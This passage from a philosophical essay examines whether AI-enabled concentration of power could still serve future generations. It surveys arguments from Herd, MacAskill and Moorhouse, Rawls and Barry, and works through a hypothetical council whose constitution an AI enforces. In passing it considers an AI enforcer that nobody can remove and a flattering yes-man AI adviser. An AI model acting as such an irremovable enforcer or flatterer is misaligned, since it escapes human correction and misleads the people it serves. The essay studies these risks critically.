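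A welfarist should still worry about Ana. Suppose there is a 2% chance each decade that the council turns harsh and stays that way. The chance that Ana lives to see this over eighty years is about 15%. The chance that she or her descendants see it over five hundred years is about 64%. Voters in a democracy might choose harsh rulers just as often, but could usually remove them a few years later.

The AI constitution removes the risk that the rulers will change their minds, but it also preserves their mistakes. If the founders of 2110 were wrong about digital minds, for example, later people would suffer from that mistake and be unable to correct it, however large their allowances.

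These are strong reasons for self-government, but they depend on rulers and founders being fallible. If an AI could somehow guarantee that Rui's life would go just as well without a vote, a person who values respect would still see a loss, but a welfarist would not.

An example from private life illustrates the second view. A woman of forty has a fortune that her parents left her in trust. The trustees invest it brilliantly and pay for anything she wants, but they will never let her manage it. She would probably have less money if they did. Most people would still think she could reasonably object to being treated as a child. Being rich doesn't remove her objection and may make it more pressing, because extra money would do little for her, while control over her own affairs might mean a great deal.

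This wrong may not outweigh everything else. Someone dying of malaria in a democracy would have excellent reasons to change places with Rui. Schmidt's account of respect partly allows for this. It requires giving everyone enough freedom, and also forbids severe and unjustified cuts to the freedom of people who have more than enough. A cut that prevented a catastrophe might be justified. But a council that was already secure and rich in 2110 would find it hard to name a catastrophe that only a permanent ban on elections could prevent.

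### Binding later generations for their own good

Defenders of constitutions often compare a nation that adopts one to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A nation might bind itself while calm so that it doesn't abandon free speech in a panic. But Ulysses bound himself, and Elster, who made the comparison famous, later conceded that people who write constitutions are usually trying to bind others.

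A better argument is that entrenched rules can protect later generations from the ones in between. Gosseries (2015), in *Les générations, le fleuve et l’océan*, compares generations to countries along a river, where those upstream can affect those downstream but not the other way round. A treaty that stops a country in the middle from damming the river limits its choices, but keeps water flowing to everyone below it. A ban on abolishing elections works similarly. Without it, Rui's generation could use its freedom to vote someone in as ruler for ever, leaving its grandchildren without that freedom.

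John Stuart Mill argued that freedom does not include the freedom to sell oneself into slavery. The case for stopping a generation from giving up self-government is even stronger, because it would be giving up later generations' self-government as well as its own.

Philosophers disagree about whether such protection should be part of what makes a constitution democratic. Alessandro Ferrara thinks a constitutional court should represent "the entire multi-generational people", so that the living cannot simply discard the commitments of the past. Gosseries (2025) replies in *Sovereignty across living generations* that the people now alive should decide. He thinks we can address the danger of unstable government without claiming that the dead have a democratic right to be heard.

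*Constitutions and Future Generations* describes how guarantees that protect later people from their predecessors also reduce later people's power to govern themselves. Beckman concludes that constitutional provisions meant to protect later generations from climate change are more likely to add to their domination than to protect them from it. That conclusion seems too pessimistic if a provision only preserves choices that later generations would otherwise lose, as a limit on emissions might. It is more persuasive if the provision also specifies which energy sources they must use or how much they may spend.

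That suggests a rough test of whether an entrenched rule protects later people or governs them, based on how far it leaves decisions to them. A ban on permanent office and a right to criticise the government are mostly protective. The council's fixed allowance and its ban on elections govern later people, even though the allowance is generous.

Some rules are hard to classify because people describe them as basic rights. A right to property protects a family's home from a greedy official. If the founders of 2110 extended that right without limit to every robot factory and star system, perhaps without changing its wording, it would keep most of the world's wealth with their heirs for ever, and no later majority could share it out.

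The United States came close to making a much worse rule permanent. In March 1861, Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. Its supporters presented it as a way to protect the states and keep the peace. A few states ratified it before the Civil War made it irrelevant, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. With an incorruptible enforcer, the 1861 amendment might have stayed in force long after its supporters died.

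Germany's post-war constitution contains a more defensible "eternity clause", which forbids amendments that would undermine human dignity or the country's democratic character. It was adopted in response to a dictatorship that had used the law to destroy democracy. But even this clause leaves living judges to decide what dignity requires, and the German people could still replace the constitution. If an AI enforced its own fixed reading of "dignity" for a thousand years, the same clause would have a very different effect.

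So the test has to apply to the enforcer as well as the rule. Suppose Rui's constitution only banned permanent rule and left everything else to elections. If the AI enforcing it decided for itself who counted as a permanent ruler, and nobody could ever remove it, the AI would fit that description better than anyone else.

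## Could a future controlled by a few still be good for most people?

The council may have wronged Rui and still given him a wonderful life. He is healthy, rich and free to do almost anything except change his government, and most people in history would have swapped places with him. If a few people end up controlling advanced AI, it matters a great deal whether their subjects could expect lives like his.

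### Why secure rulers might be kind

Seth Herd's *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* makes an unusually full case for optimism about a few people controlling artificial superintelligence (ASI). Herd thinks history misleads us about absolute power because no ruler has ever had it. A king who lost his throne risked torture and death for himself and his family, so he had reason to crush anyone who might become a threat. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have no such reason. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about censoring critics and torturing dissidents, but adds that spite or fanaticism could still drive a secure ruler to do both.

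Herd blames greed and ignorance for most of the other suffering under autocrats. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congolese for rubber. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would not need to force people to produce goods like rubber, and could use it to get accurate information about things like livestock numbers.

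Herd argues that "secure power probably purifies", because most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others and would rather spend eternity as a great hero than as a great villain if both were equally easy. Herd expects a ruler of average decency to become a better person if given centuries of safety and an honest adviser. Some rulers might also have good intentions from the start. 80,000 Hours suggests that someone could take power reluctantly, to stop a race to build unsafe AI, though it doesn't find this or the other optimistic arguments very convincing.

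Herd gives a 90–99% chance of a good or very good outcome if one powerful person controls superintelligence, and a 1–10% chance of a very bad one, but stresses how uncertain these numbers are. Whether such a future is better than extinction in expectation can depend on where the risk falls in that range. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a good outcome 1, and a very bad one −10. At a 1% risk, the expected value is 0.99 − 0.1, or 0.89. At a 10% risk, it is 0.9 − 1, or −0.1, which is slightly worse than extinction.

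Herd has little direct evidence for the claim about secure power, which is to be expected if nobody has ever had such power. The main historical example is serfdom in Russia, and Herd says that everything in that example came from asking AI models.

Security also gives a ruler one less reason to be kind, because a ruler who fears nobody doesn't need to win people over the way Sultan Qaboos did in Oman.

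*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives a self-interested reason for a secure ruler to treat people well, although it is about an AI ruler. A ruler who expects to stay in power for a very long time benefits when subjects prosper, because they produce things the ruler wants. Full automation would remove that reason for a human ruler, and subjects would have to rely on the ruler's goodwill.

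### What a thousandth would buy

They might not have to want it very much. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought expects the people who make society's decisions after AGI to be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today. Suppose output grows a millionfold and the rulers keep 99.9% of it. Everyone else then shares

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 times today's output.

If average income today is $20,000, as in Ana's example, and the population stays the same, that comes to $20 million per person a year. The rulers would hardly notice the cost. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* similarly suggests that a tiny amount of redistribution might let even the poor "live like kings".

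A millionfold increase is about 20 doublings, so an economy that doubled every year would get there in about 20 years, while one growing at 2% a year would take about 700. Growth on that scale would also run into physical limits on Earth. People now use about 20 terawatts of energy, and about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the planet. At today's energy use per dollar, an economy a million times larger would need over 100 times that much sunlight, so it would require far more efficient technology or a great deal of industry in space.

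Even if the growth happens, what each person gets depends on how much the rulers give and how many people share it.

| Share the rulers give away | Yearly income per person, today's population | Yearly income per person, 1,000 times the population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20 million | $20,000 |
| 0.001% | $200,000 | $200 |
| 0.00001% | $2,000 | $2 |

A population that grows by 3% a year becomes a thousand times larger in about 234 years. Rich countries now have too few births to replace their populations, so ordinary families may never produce such growth. But Astral Codex Ten points out that artificial wombs and robot nannies could let one person have thousands or even millions of children. If every child received a basic income, somebody would have to limit how many children people have. Digital minds could multiply much faster. If they counted as people with a claim on the gift and doubled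 every month, they would use up the thousandfold gain in ten months.

The rulers' tastes matter even more than the population. Forethought doubts that a very rich person will run out of things to buy and start giving money away, because some selfish wants have no natural limit. A ruler might want to own galaxies as collector's items, build ever more shrines to himself, or have more giant artworks than a rival.

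Suppose two rulers each give the public 0.1% of an economy the size of today's. Both care about the public's income in the same way, with each doubling counting equally. The first also gets equal satisfaction from each doubling of his own wealth, while the second gets equal satisfaction from each extra dollar. If R is total output, g is the gift and w is the weight each puts on the public, they maximise

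First ruler: ln(R − g) + w ln g, which gives g = wR ÷ (1 + w)

Second ruler: (R − g) + w ln g, which gives g = w.

The first ruler always gives the public 0.1% of output, so after a millionfold increase the public gets a thousand times today's total output. The second ruler isn't cruel, but he spends all his additional wealth on more shrines. However rich he becomes, the public gets 0.1% of *today's* output, or $20 per person a year.

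Today's billionaires offer some evidence about generosity. Forethought estimates that they hold about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Forethought takes this to suggest that great wealth doesn't make people much more altruistic. But 6% is sixty times the 0.1% in the example, so rulers no more generous than today's billionaires could still make everyone extremely rich. However, billionaires give to causes they choose, such as universities and museums, and their giving earns them tax relief and admiration, which a ruler above the law would have less use for.

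In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, Herd debates these questions with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it. cousin_it points out that the early United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans, and took their land anyway. A generous ruler might also prefer to spend his spare resources on new creatures designed to his taste. If there are several rulers, cousin_it expects them to compete, and those who spend the least on ordinary people to win.

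Herd replies that rivals can't spend everything on weapons forever, and that even 1% of a fast-growing economy would make people richer than they have ever been. Astral Codex Ten describes a possible future in which rulers of different planets compete for settlers by offering better conditions. That could work if the rulers want settlers and let people leave, but a ruler who can create as many companions as he wants would do neither.

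The calculation also depends on the gift continuing, which the rulers decide anew each year. A family that has lived on $20 million a year for three generations may own nothing that could support it if the payments stop. A thousand times today's output, shared at a ruler's discretion, is therefore worth less to later generations than it sounds, and how much less depends on the ruler's character.

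### Who seeks power

Psychologists have studied political leaders' characters mainly by asking experts to rate them. Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros used personality ratings from more than 1,800 scholars to compare 157 leaders who ran in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019 (summarised by the University of Amsterdam's communication research institute, ASCoR, 2020). Nai and Toros counted 14 of the leaders, including Putin, Erdoğan and Trump, as having autocratic tendencies.

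The autocrats scored lower on agreeableness and emotional stability. They scored higher on the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy (here a personality trait, not a diagnosis) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). The difference on the dark triad remained when Nai and Toros compared the autocrats only with right-wing leaders who were not autocrats.

Fourteen leaders is a small group, and the raters already knew how they behaved. A scholar who thinks a president is dismantling the courts will probably not rate him as agreeable. The study is therefore weak evidence that dark personalities cause autocracy, but it also gives little support to the hope that people who gather power are typical of humanity.

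Elections don't reliably screen out such people. In a study of 122 candidates in 55 national elections, Nai found that candidates did better if experts rated them higher on conscientiousness, openness or psychopathy. *Ripping the public apart*, which covers more than 90 leading candidates in 40 elections, links leaders' dark traits to greater hostility between supporters of rival parties. Democracy may help more by letting people remove leaders than by choosing nicer ones.

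A takeover using AI might also favour different people from those who win power now. *Dictators Differ From Democratically Elected Leaders in Facial Warmth* reports that, in a sample of 160 leaders, 63% of the dictators had military experience, compared with 11% of the democratically elected leaders. Someone who seized power with an AI workforce wouldn't need to command soldiers or intimidate party officials. He might be an engineer who understands the technology well and has no particular wish to hurt anyone. But he would still be willing to take control of everybody else, which many decent people would refuse to do.

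### What power does to people

Herd's theory predicts that people with secure power will behave better over time. For *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan, Christian Zehnder and colleagues ran experiments that come fairly close to testing this. They made some participants leaders, with complete freedom to divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could earn more by choosing options that left the group as a whole with less.

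In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders took these options more often if they had more followers or more freedom of choice. The second experiment, with 240 people, followed leaders over time. Leaders who had scored higher on honesty beforehand behaved better at first, but power still corrupted them.

These leaders had no rivals and nobody could punish them, so insecurity cannot easily explain what they did. Herd could fairly answer that they still wanted the money, whereas a ruler with a superintelligence would have more than he could spend. An experiment that lasts an afternoon also can't tell us much about how someone would behave over a century in power.

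Power may also bring out existing differences between people. For *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), Katherine DeCelles and colleagues asked some people to write about a time when they had felt powerful and others to write about an ordinary day. Everyone could then take up to ten points from a shared pool. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whether or not being moral was important to their sense of self. Among those who wrote about power, people who considered being moral important to their sense of self took about 5.5 points, and the others took about 7.5.

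Psychologists have often failed to replicate the effects of brief writing exercises like this one, so the exact figures are not very reliable. If the pattern is real, both the optimists and the pessimists are partly right, and much depends on who gets the power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 scenario, used to think the best protection was for good people to build AGI first. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he writes that he now expects events to be chaotic enough to tempt even the "good guys" to abuse their power.

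### How people fare under autocrats

People in more democratic countries report better wellbeing and kinder personalities, according to a study republished in Beautiful Minds' *Citizens in democratic countries have more benevolent traits, fewer malevolent traits, and greater well-being*. Participants chose to fill in questionnaires on a website, and democratic countries also tend to be richer, so the correlation doesn't show that democracy makes people happier.

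Economists have better evidence on income. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu and colleagues compared 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. They allowed for permanent differences between countries and for the slumps that often come just before a dictatorship falls, and estimated that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20% over 25 years. This gain is useful but tiny compared with the thousandfold increase that a generous ruler might provide.

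How much autocrats differ from one another may matter more than how they perform on average. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They found that growth often changed noticeably after an autocrat died, for better or worse, but they found no clear effect after the death of a democratic leader. The contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea fits this pattern.

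Results under autocrats vary widely, but a country with a bad one has at least been able to wait for him to die. If AI lets a ruler or his constitution last indefinitely, later generations will have to live with the result, good or bad.

It is hard to say how much superintelligent advice would improve the chance that a few rulers would govern well for most people. Famines in India killed many millions of people under British rule, and cousin_it observes that they stopped after independence. The economist Amartya Sen explained such patterns partly by the free press, which reports hunger early, and partly by elections, which a government will lose if it lets voters starve. An AI adviser could do the work of the press by telling a ruler exactly how many people were hungry, but the ruler would still need a motive to help them.

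### Would good advice make good rulers?

Herd expects a ruler's values to improve through long conversations with an honest superintelligence. The ruler would hear critics call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and would almost certainly ask the AI whether they had a point. He could order the AI to flatter him, but Herd thinks this would be harder than ordinary self-deception because the ruler would remember giving the order.

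According to cousin_it, such a ruler would never accept an honest adviser. Rulers have always liked yes-men, and a yes-man AI would let a ruler drift into a private world where other people seemed less and less real. Another participant in the discussion compares the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever she asks for and never faces a difficulty unless she requests one. She might conceivably ask the AI to help her become a wise and generous adult, but that isn't the most likely request.

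Herd replies that the ruler needs only slightly more goodwill than ill will, and a moment to tell the AI to make people's lives better, even if he never grows wiser. This is a good answer if the aim is to feed and house everyone and cure their diseases, but it is much weaker if the aim is a future close to the best possible one, because people disagree about what that would be.

In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says he is surprised by how many people think a world ruled by one person would have quite a good chance of a near-best future. They assume that anyone who thought for long enough with superintelligent help would reach the right moral view and act on it.

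*Convergence and Compromise*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that even under good conditions, it is unlikely that most people with power would agree on what is good, be right about it, and want to act on what they had learned. All three would be needed for moral convergence to be enough for a good future.

Powerful people might not want to begin reflecting on their ethics. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after a million years of ethical reflection, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger. Few people would return the present because of this. Powerful people may likewise ask their AI how to achieve what they already want, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. If the AI did try to change their minds, its arguments might have no effect on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining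 online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

Suppose everyone does reflect. If there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks, they may be strange and demanding. Someone could accept them and not care, or avoid learning them for fear of having to act on them. If there are no such facts, people are less likely to be repelled by the conclusions they reach, but there is little reason to expect them all to agree. For example, two rulers might both decide to fill the universe with pleasure but disagree about which experiences are best and what sort of mind should have them.

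Past moral progress offers only limited reassurance that the values of a few rulers would improve. People who grew up with modern values will naturally see history as moving towards those values. Some of today's moral agreement also came from outside pressure. The Mormon church endorsed polygamy until the US government pushed hard against it, and in 1890 the church's president said he had received a revelation forbidding new plural marriages. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A ruler with no equals would face no such pressure, towards either better or worse values.

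*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume people discover moral truths by reflecting. If people discover them in some other way, perhaps through experience or feeling, then a ruler who thinks for a thousand years in comfort may not find them, especially since he might never have met the people his decisions affect.

### Bargaining between moral views

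MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in a future where only some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, find the right values and bargain with everyone else. The philosopher Toby Ord calls this kind of bargaining moral trade. Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. If Bob agrees to recycle in exchange for Annie no longer dropping litter, both think the world has improved.

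Much larger bargains may be possible in space. One group might want the Milky Way to be a pleasant home for people much like us, while another wants as much happiness as possible and doesn't mind where. If the first group kept this galaxy and the second took all the others, each would get nearly everything it wanted. A minority that cared about digital minds could also pay an indifferent majority to treat those minds well. Superintelligent negotiators could find such deals and write contracts that nobody could break.

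Trade works less well between groups whose wants have no limit. If two groups each have a precise and different plan for every galaxy, they may have no better option than to split the galaxies between them. A minority with the right values would then get roughly what its own share can produce.

Threats could do far more damage. If Bob hates cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't care about it, Alice can threaten to torture animals unless Bob pays her. If he pays, she uses the money for things he considers worthless. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat to show that she is serious. A group with good values is especially vulnerable to threats, because it has more to lose from cruelty and is less willing to make threats.

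A few such threats could outweigh a great deal of good. Many moral views give suffering more weight than happiness, and some kinds of suffering might take fewer resources to produce. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they haven't studied threats in depth. Other researchers have published little about them, because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. Laws against extortion would help, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that every group would agree to them and obey them.

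Concentrated power undermines trade even without threats, because a small group may include no one with the best values. Suppose one person in a hundred would reach those values after reflection. If Ana's council were twelve people chosen at random, it would have a 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%, chance of including at least one of them. If only one person in a thousand would, the chance would be about 1%. A city of a million people would almost certainly include hundreds, even at the lower rate. The council is not a random sample, so its actual odds could be better or worse, but given what the experts reported about autocrats, it would be rash to assume they are better.

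People outside the council may have excellent values but nothing the council wants in trade. Ana could offer her paintings, but the council already has a machine that paints better. Having a single ruler might end the danger of threats, because nobody would have enough power to threaten him or much reason to threaten anyone else for resources. But it would do so by ending the bargaining that MacAskill and Moorhouse think gives us our best chance of a near-best future.

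### What MacAskill's estimates mean

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of the hope of convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after looking more closely at the obstacles. The last figure leaves out futures with enormous suffering, an omission he calls a big caveat.

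These are one philosopher's judgements and aren't based on data. They are also averages over every kind of future in which we survive, including democratic ones, so we can't infer from them what to expect from a council.

The 5% figure depends on how *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares futures. It defines one future as twice as good as another if a coin toss between the better future and extinction in a few hundred years is exactly as good as getting the worse one for certain. The paper describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, at peace and free to live as they like, on an Earth with its natural environment restored. Most readers would presumably take this for certain over a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction. MacAskill and Moorhouse share that instinct, which implies that the common-sense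 utopia is more than 10% as good as the best possible future, but they end up rejecting it.

One of their reasons is that the value of a future may be the product of many factors, such as how people treat digital minds, how they use space and what they think makes a life go well. Getting one badly wrong could lose most of the value even if everything else went right. If five factors each reached 60% of their best, the future would have just under 8% of the best possible value (0.6⁵). On this view, few possible futures come close to the best, and a well-meaning ruler who overlooked one moral question could lose nearly all of the value.

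### Is a very good future enough?

Ana would reasonably ask why she should care about the other 92%. Moorhouse himself warns in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* that such percentages can create the wrong mood. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one could still be far better than the world today, with joy, freedom and discovery, even though the fraction makes it sound barren.

A reader in the same discussion argues against aiming at a narrow target. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a near-best future to a small island that a ship is trying to reach. The reader would rather think of society as the ship, already passing through better and worse waters, and would work on making it steer more reliably towards the better ones. It might never reach the island, but MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves think it probably won't anyway, and a society that kept improving could still end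 up somewhere very good.

Moorhouse answered that the two approaches probably recommend similar things in practice, and gave power concentration as an example of something that looks bad for both. It does seem bad for steady improvement in particular, which depends on people noticing what is wrong and being able to change it, as voters, workers and campaigners have done. A ruling council could also improve its policies year after year, but it would fix only the problems it cared to notice.

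The researcher Carl Shulman makes a different criticism of the narrow-target view. If a future's value depends on many things all going right, fixing one of them achieves little because the rest will still be wrong. Even a tenfold improvement, from a ten-billionth of the best possible value to a billionth, leaves almost nothing. Shulman thinks it matters more to protect worlds where wealth, better reasoning and bargaining would lead people to a good result anyway, for example by preventing a "nasty whimsical permanent dictatorship".

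MacAskill replied that Shulman is right if there are a hundred factors, but that with about five it may be quite possible to fix the last one or two. He agrees that worlds where people tend to converge on good values deserve more attention. Shulman and Moorhouse disagree about much of this, but both see permanent rule by a few as one of the main ways to spoil a good future.

The narrow target therefore matters less for most people's welfare than it first appears, because a ruler can be wrong about population ethics and still give everyone an excellent life. Moral mistakes are most dangerous for those a ruler might not count as people, such as digital minds, who could greatly outnumber everyone else.

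### One controller for safety

The remaining argument for concentration is that the alternatives could kill everyone. Companies racing to build superintelligence have reason to cut corners on safety, while a developer with no competitors could take its time. 80,000 Hours adds that having one controller would reduce the danger of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and that war between great powers would be impossible if one country held all the power.

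Herd particularly emphasizes misuse. A gun gives its owner a small, fixed amount of power, but an AI that can design new weapons and better AI is more like a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. If millions of people had one, defenders would need a defense against every weapon that any of them might invent. Herd thinks that only constant surveillance of everybody could prevent disaster, and whoever ran the surveillance would hold the concentrated power that sharing AI was supposed to break up.

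A small group could control AI and still share its benefits with the public. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* describes a scenario in which a government with a monopoly on superintelligence still lets people use AI to develop new medicines, with monitoring that blocks requests for bioweapons.

On the other side, cousin_it argues that defences improve along with weapons. If someone designs a virus in a basement, someone else's AI can design the cure, and the police will have drones that shoot down an assassin's. Herd answers that defences have to work against every kind of weapon, and a single exception could be fatal. That serious worry is a reason to restrict the most dangerous abilities, but not to give the people who restrict them control of the economy, the army and everyone's income. Herd and cousin_it agree that it would be better not to build superintelligence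 yet, or to build one that follows good values instead of one person's orders.

The S × F model gives a rough idea of how much safety would have to improve to make up for lost flourishing. In MacAskill's illustration, survival is 80% and flourishing is 10%, so the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. Suppose a single controller would halve the risk of catastrophe, which raises survival to 90%. The future would still be worth 8% if flourishing fell to 8.9%, a drop of about a ninth. If concentrated power reduced flourishing by more than that, the future would be worth less than 8% even though the risk had halved.

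That calculation assumes that the controller is already in place. As 80,000 Hours points out, the struggle to become the controller could itself be very dangerous. If each side believes that the winner will rule for ever, each has reason to take great risks to avoid losing. A government that is about to lose might sabotage its rival's data centres or start a war, and companies might switch on systems they don't trust. If the struggle cancelled half of the gain in safety, survival would be only 85%, and the trade would be worthwhile only if flourishing stayed above 9.4%. If it cancelled the whole gain, people would have given up their say in the future without becoming any safer.

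## What do theories of justice between generations say must be passed on?

If people in the 2030s hand control of AI to a single developer for the sake of safety, Ana can't object because she hasn't been born, and she has nothing to offer them in return for a better deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that the living have permanent, one-sided power over people in the distant future, while power among contemporaries can shift. Philosophers who think the living still have duties to later people disagree about what is owed: wealth, institutions, opportunities or as much wellbeing as possible.

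### Rawls and just institutions

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls gave the first systematic account of what justice requires between generations. He asks which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. He thinks they would allow inequalities of wealth within a generation only if the worst-off gain from them.

Applied directly across generations, that rule would forbid saving. Suppose each generation has 100 units of wealth, and every unit it saves gives the next generation two. If the first generation saves 10, it has 90 and the second has 120. The first is now the worst off and later generations can't repay it, so under the rule it should save nothing. HET Website's *Intertemporal Justice* describes this result for an economy without population growth or technical progress, and adds that Rawls was well aware of the problem.

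Rawls therefore used a different test, in which people who don't know which generation they belong to choose a rate of saving that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. On this test, while a society is too poor to support just institutions, each generation must save towards them. Once those institutions are secure, justice doesn't require people to make their descendants richer, though Rawls thought they should leave at least the equivalent of what they had received.

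Mogensen's *The good news about just saving* says that philosophers widely regard Rawls's attempts at a theory of justice between generations as failures. One difficulty is that people who care only about their own interests have no obvious reason to save for later generations, since their choice can't change what earlier generations left them. Rawls first assumed that they would care about their descendants, then dropped the assumption. But someone who doubts his derivation can still think that just institutions are the right thing to save for.

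By Rawls's standard, the council has failed Ana, and a larger allowance wouldn't help, because just institutions, as he understands them, guarantee equal basic liberties, including the right to vote and stand for office. A world that left her a smaller income of $87,000 a year and a working parliament could meet the standard. A rich democracy with secure institutions wouldn't owe future people an AI boom, although a country too poor to run courts and schools might need one. The rich democracy's main duty during the transition would be to keep its institutions working once machines had made its government less dependent on citizens.

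### Barry and other people's ideas of a good life

The political philosopher Brian Barry starts from the premise that all human beings are equal, whenever they live. According to *Brian Barry, Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, a set of teaching notes on his essay, he allows unequal outcomes if they result from people's own choices. Nobody chooses the world they inherit, so in his view it is unjust to leave later people in worse conditions than ours.

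Barry then argues that we owe later people the opportunity to live well by their own ideas of a good life. He rejects the satisfaction of wants as the thing to sustain, because people might learn to be happy among plastic trees with electronic birds singing in them. If they didn't even miss real trees, he thinks something horrible would have happened to them. He also rejects sustaining the chance to live a good life as *we* understand it, because forming one's own idea of a good life is an essential part of being human.

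We can't predict those ideas, but people will need food, clean water, housing, health care and education to pursue almost any of them. Barry calls such needs vital interests, and counts being able to take part in social and political life among them.

Suppose Ana's neighbour Tomás wants to run the local schools and answer to voters for the results. His allowance will pay for almost any hobby, but it can't give him that role. Ana, who only wants to paint, may never notice the restriction. By Barry's standard both have a complaint, because the council has closed off a way of living that either might have chosen, and neither of them caused this.

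Barry limits what the living owe by making each generation responsible for its own size. On his view, we must leave enough for a population no larger than today's, and if later people let theirs grow, they must bear the consequences. Without some limit like this, no inheritance would be large enough for a society of digital minds that could double every month. But a copied digital mind didn't choose how many copies would be made. It seems fairer to give the copies a claim on whoever made them than to give them none.

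Barry also worried that we might leave enough for the future as a whole, but that a few people would take most of it. He thought injustice within a later generation would almost inevitably grow out of injustice within ours, so being fair to future people requires reducing inequality now. If AI ends wages, inherited shares could pass today's inequality directly to later generations.

### Enough of what?

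Meyer and Roser (2009) argue in *Enough for the Future* that justice between generations is about making sure people have enough. Like Harman's account of harm, their view avoids the non-identity problem, because it counts someone as harmed if an act leaves her below a threshold.

Sufficiency theorists agree that we have strong reasons to help people reach the threshold, and many think these reasons change once people are above it. Some say justice then requires nothing more, while others say people above the threshold still have claims, but weaker ones.

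A theory that ignores everything above the sufficiency threshold has trouble explaining how theft can harm the rich. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a burglar who takes a new convertible from a rich owner's mansion. The owner still has far more than enough, so on a pure threshold view the burglar hasn't harmed him. A similar problem arises when Ana's council withholds most of an equal share from her, at least if she has a claim to that share. A sufficiency theorist can avoid the problem by also counting someone as harmed if an act leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

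Even more oddly, if justice requires nothing above the line, as the pure version holds, and nobody has a right to be born, justice may give us no reason to prefer a future full of flourishing people to one with no people. Anyone who thinks a good AI transition matters because it allows a great many excellent lives would then need a reason other than justice, such as the value of those lives or respect for what earlier people built.

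Another question is where to set the threshold. Timmer, in *Intergenerational justice and freedom from deprivation*, uses several, and gives absolute priority to bringing people up to the lowest over providing benefits above the highest. One could, for example, set thresholds for survival, a decent life and equal standing as a citizen. Ana would be above the first two and below the third.

Even with a single line, whether Ana passes depends on what it measures. She passes easily if it measures income. She probably also passes if it measures basic needs, because a lack of elections doesn't make people physically ill, as a lack of food does wherever they live.

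The capabilities view gives the opposite answer. Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes taking part in politics, and she holds that a surplus of one capability can't make up for the lack of another. So Ana's excellent health care can't compensate for her having no say in government. Capabilities theorists and needs theorists can agree that justice means giving everyone enough and still disagree about whether the council has done so.

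### Only total wellbeing counts

Utilitarians think we should produce as much wellbeing as possible, whoever has it and whenever they live. This gives future people enormous weight. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt 2022) cites a relatively conservative estimate of about ten thousand future people for each person alive today. Rawls hoped to avoid a theory in which the interests of so many possible people dominate everything the living do.

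A utilitarian has no objection to the council as such, and would compare how well people fare under it and under the parliaments. Suppose average wellbeing would be 100 under the council and 90 under the parliaments, and that either set of founders has a 30% chance of making a serious moral mistake that halves wellbeing. The council's constitution would preserve the mistake for ever, while the parliaments would correct theirs after a century.

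| | Expected wellbeing in the first century | In each later century |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 85 | 85 |
| Parliaments | 76.5 | 90 |

The council does better at first, but the parliaments catch up in total after about 270 years. A utilitarian who takes the long view should therefore prefer the parliaments, even though they are worse at almost everything except changing their minds. (Voters might also introduce new mistakes, which would delay the date or remove the advantage altogether.)

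Barrett and Schmidt also offer an argument for people who aren't utilitarians. In a war or natural disaster, most of us think that saving many lives can override other principles. Choices about the long-term future could affect trillions of lives, so perhaps total wellbeing should settle those choices too. Some philosophers reply that small benefits to many people can never outweigh a great harm to one, or that creating happy people isn't good in itself. Suspending rights during a flood is also very different from suspending them for every generation to come.

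Utilitarians disagree about how much inequality matters. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks anyone concerned with the distant future should care far more about sustainable growth than about inequality, because the effects of growth compound. Schmidt and Daan Juijn reply that more equal societies are probably less likely to let an elite capture their political institutions. Elite capture seems the more pressing concern for a society about to automate its economy.

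### Viatopia

MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026) proposes a goal for people who don't know what the best future would be. It defines viatopia, which means "by way of this place", as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". MacAskill compares it to the high ground that lost travellers should climb before choosing a route.

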